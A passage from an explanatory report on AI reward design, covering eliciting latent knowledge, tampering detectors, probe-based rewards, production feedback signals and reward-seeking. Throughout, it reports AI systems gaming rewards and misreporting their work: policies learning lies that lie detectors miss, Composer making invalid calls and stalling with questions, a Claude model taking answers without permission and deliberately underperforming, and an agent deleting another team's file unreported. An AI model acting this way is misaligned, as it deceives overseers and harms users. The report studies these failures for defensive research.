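An agent that foresees such a change may have an incentive to prevent the retraining, since its later versions would pursue different goals. Everitt and colleagues suggest designing the agent to plan as though its current predictive model will choose all its future actions. The agent then gains nothing by protecting that model. The developer still has to make sure the reward function reads each new model correctly.

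### The vault and the two reporters

The first condition is the hardest to meet because large neural networks spread their beliefs over thousands of unlabeled internal numbers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made it a separate research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where they ask how to train a model to report its latent knowledge of events that no camera shows.

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system considers many sequences of actions. For each one, a predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast people would like best. Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the second video correctly, the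 predictor must somehow represent the picture. The developers want to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

Christiano and colleagues add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor and train it to answer questions, using examples from simple situations in which people can tell what happened. They describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

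| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it past the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect picture | No | Yes | None that people can give reliably |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss and training does not favour the translator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 videos, a perfect human simulator repeats all 50 mistakes, while a perfect direct translator has 50 correct answers marked wrong, so training favours the simulator. A reward based on the simulator's answers would again encourage the system to fool the camera.

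Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that the translator would emerge anyway, because the predictor already contains a model of the situation, but they want a method that doesn't depend on this. They test proposals with a game in which one side suggests a training method and the other looks for any consistent story in which it fails.

### Can more sensors settle it?

Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. In a more careful version of the idea, the developer trains the system with the first camera alone and secretly watches the vault through a second camera on a separate circuit. A plan that fools only the first camera will then show up on the second. The developer can't use this check too often, because repeatedly adjusting the training until the second camera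 shows no problem may select a system that fools both.

However, a capable predictor may infer that the second camera exists, for instance from the developer's past habits. A human simulator then needs only a modest extension to predict what both cameras will show and give the answer of a person who has seen both. Defenders of hidden sensors reply that a system has no reason to plan for one particular camera if all its training data come from before that camera was installed. This seems right for tampering aimed at that camera, but it doesn't help if the thief leaves a convincing fake diamond, which would fool any ordinary camera.

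In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, offered prizes for better methods. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes among 197 proposals. A winning proposal had survived the counterexamples published by then, but had not necessarily solved the problem.

One winning idea was that training could penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state hardly changes. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera a little faster in each of a series of robberies, until it goes up between two frames and the video no longer shows it being raised. At that point the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator keeps saying "stolen". But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses the meaning, and an honest reporter's answers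 would then jump more than a dishonest one's.

Other proposals rewarded reporters whose answers helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that honest answers contain the most useful information. In the counterexample, the reporter hides a code in its phrasing or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Such counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would.

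### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

Roger and colleagues built four datasets to study the vault problem experimentally. In each, several measurements are supposed to show whether an outcome occurred. Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the measurements are always right, and a larger *untrusted* part, where they may all be positive even though the outcome didn't occur. A detector has to separate these fake successes from real ones without seeing the true labels of the untrusted part.

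In the simplest dataset, each example is a short Python program with a list called a vault that starts with a Diamond object in it. A "robber" and a "protector" run code that may remove the diamond, add a rock of the same hardness, or change the function that prints the vault's contents so that it always prints "Diamond". Three checks then test the contents' shine, hardness and printed name.

| Dataset | What the detector must determine | Measurements | Model | Methods that beat the simple baselines |
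|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the object is still in the list | Three checks of the vault | 350 million parameters | Four |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will reach its profit target | GPT-4's view of what three audits would find | 1.4 billion | Three |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a given condition | Three features of a rewritten version | 7 billion | Two |
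| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Its results on the given tests | 2 billion | None |

All the methods start from a model fine-tuned to predict the measurements. On the untrusted data, its AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements would be positive was 0.93 for the diamonds, 0.91 for the stories, 0.75 for the text properties and 0.80 for the programs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector must then identify why the measurements are positive.

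Most of the methods do this with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. The most reliable method uses evidence of failed tampering. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with a measurement. The researchers train a probe to distinguish such cases from trusted ones, then apply it to cases where all the measurements are positive. This method did best on the stories and clearly beat the baselines on the text properties. "Dirtiness probing" instead looks for successes that differ from the trusted ones. A third method first erases the activation pattern that represents "all measurements are positive", so the probe has to rely on something else.

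None of these methods was close to perfect on the stories, although a model trained on the true labels was. Some probes trained only on trusted stories scored below 0.5, meaning they ranked fake successes above real ones. For the diamonds, Roger and colleagues say in one passage that the best methods performed almost as well as a model trained on the true labels, and in another that they fell well short of it, so the size of the gap is unclear.

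No method helped much on programs, where the results matter most for current training. Roger and colleagues also wrote or generated the tampering themselves, rather than having a policy learn it from a reward. A detector that depends on failed attempts may do worse against an agent that seldom fails.

Researchers have since tried related detectors on other problems. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors that look for unusual internal activity in models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead measures how far trusted examples account for a model's output. This method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of language-model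 backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants and a particular trigger sets off. A high score on planted behaviour doesn't establish that the method would catch an agent that has learned to mislead its sensors.

### Asking a model or reading its activations

The easiest way to learn what a model believes is to ask. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs about an event from many different answers, then tested how much a single question about the event's probability reveals. For the best models, that one answer recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries of their beliefs. These results don't show whether the best models' stated probabilities would stay accurate once a reward depended on them.

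In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that researchers had trained to hide something. One gave advice that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. The team tested several ways to uncover such secrets, including methods that read the model's internal state. In all the settings, the most effective techniques involved writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue.

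A probe doesn't need the model's cooperation, but it can make the same mistake as the human simulator. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted probes to contexts in which a model complied and answered correctly. The true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same in those contexts, so the training data doesn't determine which one the probe learns. On a model that reward training had taught to answer falsely, these probes had an AUROC close to zero at the final layer, which means they were almost perfectly wrong, much like the reward function after the belief reversal. Probes fitted to a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the same model.

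Training can also shift a probe's scores without destroying the information they carry. In *Honesty Is a Race*, the researchers fitted a probe that classified logical conclusions as derivable or not with 99% accuracy, then left it unchanged while further training taught the model to bluff. Originally, a score above zero meant "derivable". After training, conclusions that couldn't be derived averaged between +2 and +13, so the old cutoff misclassified many of them. But derivable ones averaged between +22 and +27, and the probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. A new cutoff would have corrected most of the errors, but choosing one requires fresh examples with known answers.

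### Lie detectors in the training loop

Using a probe to produce rewards creates an incentive for the policy to fool the probe. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when this happens. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, a finance chief asks a company's chatbot whether anything unusual has happened, and the chatbot has notes showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

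The researchers trained a lie detector on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using true labels for 5% of the data. They then simulated raters who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average lie is worth

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

This is less than 1, the value of the truth, if the detector catches more than a third of lies. A detector that catches half of them might therefore seem good enough.

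When the policy learned by reinforcement learning from its own replies, it became overwhelmingly deceptive if the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. The policy can learn to tell the kind of lies that the detector misses. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the trained policy's replies were deceptive, compared with 8% when the detector caught 95%.

Training directly on a fixed set of paired replies kept deception below 25% for realistic detectors. This method gives the policy little chance to discover what fools the detector. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model also helped keep the policy honest. When the penalty was weak and the detector caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of replies were undetected lies. With the weakest penalty, the policy answered every question with the same vague template about what "initial reports suggest".

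Giving the policy a more accurate reward model generally made it more deceptive for a given detector. This is expected, because a better copy of a flawed reward contains more precise information about the flaws.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, obtained a better result with a similar safeguard. They trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Probes marked claims that were probably false, and Gemma then chose to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores formed part of the reward. The researchers fitted all the probes to the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web.

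The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the reduction came from catching and correcting claims while the system wrote. Without probes or corrections, the trained policy made 10% fewer false claims. It made about as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Gemini also graded the final results, so the evaluation could share errors with the training labels, though the team audited samples by hand.

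The experiment also gives some support to the idea that a model's activations contain more information than its written answers. When the researchers used probes to choose the best of 256 attempted corrections, the chosen corrections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than when they used the same model's written grades.

The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text, so the policy could raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations. Cundy and Gleave used the same setup, and their policy still found wording that fooled a weak detector. Prasad and colleagues say that with further training, their policy might also learn to fool the probes.

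A frozen copy's beliefs can also differ from the policy's. If an agent learns from a log file that a backup has failed and then reports that it succeeded, a copy that sees only the report can't tell that it is false. A reward based on the copy's beliefs is output grading with a better-informed judge. To reward the policy's own beliefs, as Hibbard proposed, the developer has to read them from the model that training is changing.

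### Probes that follow the model

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tried this. It used the probe's score directly as a training loss, without a reinforcement-learning reward. A simple probe computes

$$z = w \cdot h + b$$

where h is the list of activations at one point in the text, and w and b are the probe's fitted numbers. A positive z indicates the unwanted property. The loss is max(0, 1 + z), which falls to zero once z reaches −1.

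If w and b stay fixed, the model can reduce the loss by shifting its activations along one of thousands of directions and changing nothing else. This happened in experiments on models that complied with harmful requests. The loss from the fixed probes fell to zero, but the models remained harmful. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, training had changed Θ but not S.

The researchers then refitted the probes after every update by running the same labelled examples through the current model. When the model's activations shifted, refitting updated the probe to match the new direction, and this time the model's behaviour changed. They used the method to make Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. On 100 prompts that pressured the model to contradict its own stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of probes. Its performance on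 general tests stayed about the same.

Here, new probes fitted to the trained models still identified dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. This is some evidence against the worry that training against a probe makes the property impossible to detect, but the new probes were tested on held-out examples of the kind used to train them, which is the easiest case.

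The probe penalises an unwanted property but doesn't specify what a good answer is. A model whose ability to refuse had been removed learned to treat a request for a bomb tutorial as a request for a "bomb dish" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. In these experiments the models almost never refused outright, and many of their replies were broken text. The honesty experiment didn't have this problem, and when asked to argue that *T. rex* never existed, the model replied that the animal was real.

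Belief-based rewards remain largely untested on large models. Hibbard's proposal and the vault are theoretical, and the tampering benchmarks used models of at most 7 billion parameters. The largest model in the training experiments had 14 billion, far fewer than a frontier model has. Those experiments also rewarded truthful or harmless text. None rewarded an agent for what it believed about the state of a computer or a room, where it could have tampered with a real sensor.

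Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend in deception between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and they are unsure what would happen in much larger models. Lie detectors become more accurate as models grow, which should reduce deception, but a larger reward model would also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model helped keep the policy honest in these experiments, but developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak penalties.

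## Rewards in deployed products and production training

Much of the research on reward models relies on small models, planted flaws or simulated users. Companies with popular products can train on how real users react, and several have described the results. These companies usually add up weighted scores from several judges, and the weights determine which judge prevails when the judges disagree.

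### The thumbs-up in ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and why the company's checks did not detect it.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a mix of reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

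Adding a new signal can make training favour flattery even when the old signal has no fault. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs ratings 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training favours it.

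OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, and OpenAI reports no test that removed the changes one at a time. It is therefore unknown how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed to the problem.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation at that stage measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. But its A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to what that reward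 was training the model to increase.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This resembles hindsight feedback with real users in place of simulated ones. It should help when flattery leads to a disappointment that the user notices, but some people may stay satisfied with a flatterer for years. According to OpenAI's later account, problems such as deception or unreliability can now block a launch even when the A/B results look good, a safeguard that doesn't depend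 on users' satisfaction.

### Hearts for Meta AI

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports Meta's direct test of what happens as the weight on users' approval rises. The measure of approval was the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, which they do for only about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a reply was to get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and both were scored by reward models trained on expert annotators' judgments. Each version then answered about a million prompts from real users.

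| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 and 1,280. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

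The goodbyes are reward hacking. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The policy learned to say goodbye without first satisfying the user, as usually happens before a real goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye repeatedly. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues report visible hacking only at the weight of 0.3, but the share of replies with "bye" had already nearly tripled at 0.1.

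Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

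When rewards are added together, enough extra hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness. The Meta team suggests counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye would then still earn credit at the natural end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting.

### Code that stays in the project

A programmer's behaviour after accepting an AI agent's help contains more information than an instant rating, because she has to work with the result. The coding company Cursor has used such behaviour to train Composer, the model in its editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if it does well. The short cycle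 keeps the data close to what the current model would do. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but the tests measured what users did rather than scores on a simulated task.

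A user keeping an edit doesn't prove that the code is good. Most feedback arrives within an hour of the agent's suggestion, and a user may keep code that she hasn't read closely or that fails a month later. Cursor expects feedback to improve as agents take on longer jobs, because users will then judge a complete task instead of a single edit.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as malformed requests to read a file or run a command, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded training examples containing these calls, so Composer could fail this way without penalty. Discarded examples produce no updates, so the habit probably spread indirectly. Training made ordinary failed attempts less likely, which made everything else, including invalid calls, more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

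Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she rejects it, while a question scores 0. If she would keep the edit 40% of the time, it scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores higher. Questions are welcome when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in Cursor's reward function ever reversed the incentive to ask, and the share of replies with edits started to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

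### Do real users keep a model honest?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on real use creates more openings for reward hacking, since a model can exploit any stage between the user's behaviour and the final reward, but they argue that hacking is also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no evidence outside the benchmark to show that the score is wrong. Real users have work to finish and complain when a model cheats instead of doing it, so their complaints serve as bug reports for attempted hacks.

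The GPT-4o episode partly supports them. The evaluations missed the problem, but OpenAI could see it from early use within about two days of full release. However, a small group of real users had tried the same model before the release and liked it. Users are good at catching failures that get in their way, such as a broken command or a useless question, but worse at catching failures that please them or that they can't see.

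Cursor's reward hacks also show how user complaints can fail to affect the reward. The broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so they didn't lower the reward. Both hacks arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted, which is consistent with Jackson and colleagues' correct claim that raising a reward that truly does so must by definition produce a better model.

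*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website of the Reward Hacking in the Wild project, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, labelling 1,566 as overeagerness, 622 as destructive actions, 328 as sycophancy, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Users do catch some cheating, then, but nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to estimate how much cheating went unseen. A deleted folder is much easier to notice than a weakened test, which may explain part of the difference in the counts.

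Tencent uses real edits as training data without turning them into a score. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on what programmers finally wrote. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text just before and after the cursor. It tracks the text between them until the programmer moves on, then uses the final version as the right answer. Another language model trims this to a length that someone could check in seconds. In production, programmers accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%.

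A score of −1 marks a model's code as bad, while a corrected version also contains the code the model should have written. Training on corrections also leaves fewer loopholes like those Composer exploited, because asking a question or sending a broken call doesn't change the target. But if the programmer accepts a suggestion without noticing a bug, the bug becomes part of the target. The acceptance rate has the same limit, since it measures what people accepted at a glance, not whether the code worked.

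### What goes into a coding model's reward

Besides training on real use, Cursor trains on coding tasks set in copies of its own working environment. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the main reward for these tasks depends on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is and whether it follows good engineering practice. Further rewards cover coding style and communication, and penalties discourage poor use of tools, such as writing a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. This combines outcome verification, output grading and process supervision in one number. The description doesn't give the weights, so outsiders can't work out how much correctness counts relative to tidy code.

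During training, Cursor's Composer model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for such behaviour and occasionally adds a reward to correct it, though this only works if somebody notices the behaviour.

Another term penalises effort, so that the model answers easy requests quickly and still works hard on difficult ones:

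$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here x combines the amount of text the model reads and writes, its tool calls and its turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 0 to 3 adds 2 points to the penalty, but raising it from 96 to 99 adds only 0.3. Under this penalty, the model learned to make several tool calls at once.

Cursor also doesn't divide by the spread of scores, a step that pushed Turtel and colleagues' forecasting model toward certainty. This division can cause a different problem when a reward has many small parts. If two equally correct attempts score 1.00 and 0.98 because of a difference in style, dividing gives them Ψ values of +1 and −1, the same values they would get if one had succeeded and the other had failed.

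OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's rewards in 2025 is less specific. OpenAI lists what its reward signals measure, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it, but not which judge assesses each one. Of these companies, Meta gave the most precise numbers, for an experiment with three models.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A policy that learns to exploit one reward may also change in ways unrelated to that reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 study by Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training a model on overt reward hacking makes it misbehave more on unrelated prompts, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The suggested reason is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. According to a Ukrainian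 news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm, successful hacking on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When the examples came only from tasks without oversight, hacking that required the model to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. GPT-4.1 changed more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were all synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for hacking to carry over between them, and the models copied examples instead of discovering the hacks through a reward.

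One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable in this setting. Hacking then no longer goes against the developer's instructions, so training is less likely to teach the model to ignore the developer's wishes. Højmark and colleagues note that this can still have undesirable effects elsewhere.

Good behaviour can also generalise. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its models on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the core results on an open 20-billion-parameter model after 100 training steps. They found much weaker effects on other models and attribute this mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

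### Working for the grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, study a possible motive for such changes. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it models its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to distinguish this from reward hacking. A simple game-playing agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a grader. A coding model that considers faking a test result, but decides not to because it thinks a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without hacking.

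A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developer wants act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the two motives are hard to tell apart from behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing what the model believes about the grader. They write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, that describe a world where the grader prefers one thing and the developer or the users prefer the opposite. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped, then give both copies the same tasks.

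Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because a model may think it is a test. One model called such a statement a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. The documents also have to describe two parties in conflict. If they said only that the grader likes a certain coding style, a model might infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake.

Let R be the rate of some behaviour f. The measure is

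$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants } f)-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and in each case the other party wants the reverse of what the grader wants. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Before applying the measure to o3, the researchers checked it on models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks it picked out the right one each time.

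They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run that trained for capabilities but included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
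| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the late version, the model almost stopped lying when it believed in an honest grader. When it believed in a grader that rewards finishing, it lied about as much as it had before any documents, so it was already behaving as though finishing was what counted. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence on neutral choices of coding style also grew during the run, while the balance between the other parties changed little. In a further experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

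These versions of o3 aren't the one that OpenAI released, but Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of the same tendency in other frontier models. One of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models got hold of a task's correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the model was using that representation.

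A developer who finds a model misbehaving will normally penalise the behaviour. If the model is reward-seeking, it may learn only that graders penalise this behaviour in this setting, and continue to do whatever it expects graders to reward. It may also do well on alignment tests because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded there. Its behaviour where no grader exists is hard to predict from its training.

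The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The difference has no clear explanation yet, because Olmo 3 and o3 had different training and this was a course project on a single model family. Still, the finding suggests that training with verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

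### How unrewarded habits spread

A trait can become more common in training without earning anything itself. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each possible reply by a factor w, which averages 1 because probabilities must still add up to 1. Let z be 1 for replies with some trait and 0 for the rest. The share of replies with the trait then changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$$

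This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If 20% of replies have the trait and the update makes those replies 1.1 times as likely on average, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, and the share rises to 22%. The reason for the higher scores doesn't matter, so replies that speculate about the grader could spread this way if they score a little higher, even though no reward includes such speculation as a criterion.

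*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a toy policy. The reward depended only on each action's hidden quality, and the researchers varied the correlation between that quality and an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation matched both changes closely. When no available action had the trait, training couldn't create it. This resembles the earlier finding that a flaw in a judge does no damage until the policy produces an answer that exploits it.

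Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that a developer can address the cause instead of penalising the result. Højmark and colleagues suggest that one such pressure arises because working out what the grader rewards scores well in many environments, whereas a trick that exploits a single checker helps in only one. They therefore expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover and rely on the more general strategy.

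Reward-seeking is also hard to train away. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training tasks where pursuing that goal earns a bad score. But a model that correctly predicts how its graders will score it will do well on the new tasks too, so Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied tasks alone will remove reward-seeking.

### Comparing finished models

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark that counts how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rates below come from Gray Swan and InternetUA's report on its results.

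| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes more than fooling a scoring program. In one run, a model had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A judge that checked only the free space would have given the model a full score.

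The table can't show which reward designs work best, because the models differ in size, data, safety training and much else, and their developers don't publish full details of their rewards. Even models from one company range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Results also depend on test conditions. Højmark and colleagues report that METR found a higher rate of detected cheating in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The two organisations used different tasks, so their results don't establish that OpenAI's models have improved.

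Some of the differences may not come from rewards. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate good replies, often written by another model, the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that this stage accounts for many of Gemini's safety-related traits. For two traits they studied, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, removing some small sets of prompts from training left the trait in place, but having a different teacher answer those prompts removed it. A low rate of cheating could likewise come from imitating a teacher that rarely cheats.

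Isolating the effect of a reward requires changing it within a single project, as Rosu and Wang (2026) did in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* when they trained a Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by whether it had found a behaviour they had planted. The auditor hacked both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, which was harder to exploit. The auditor still needed practice on targets with no hidden bad behaviour, because training on planted behaviours alone led to too many false alarms. With half of its training devoted to avoiding these, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude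 Opus 4.6.

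## What each design costs in oversight

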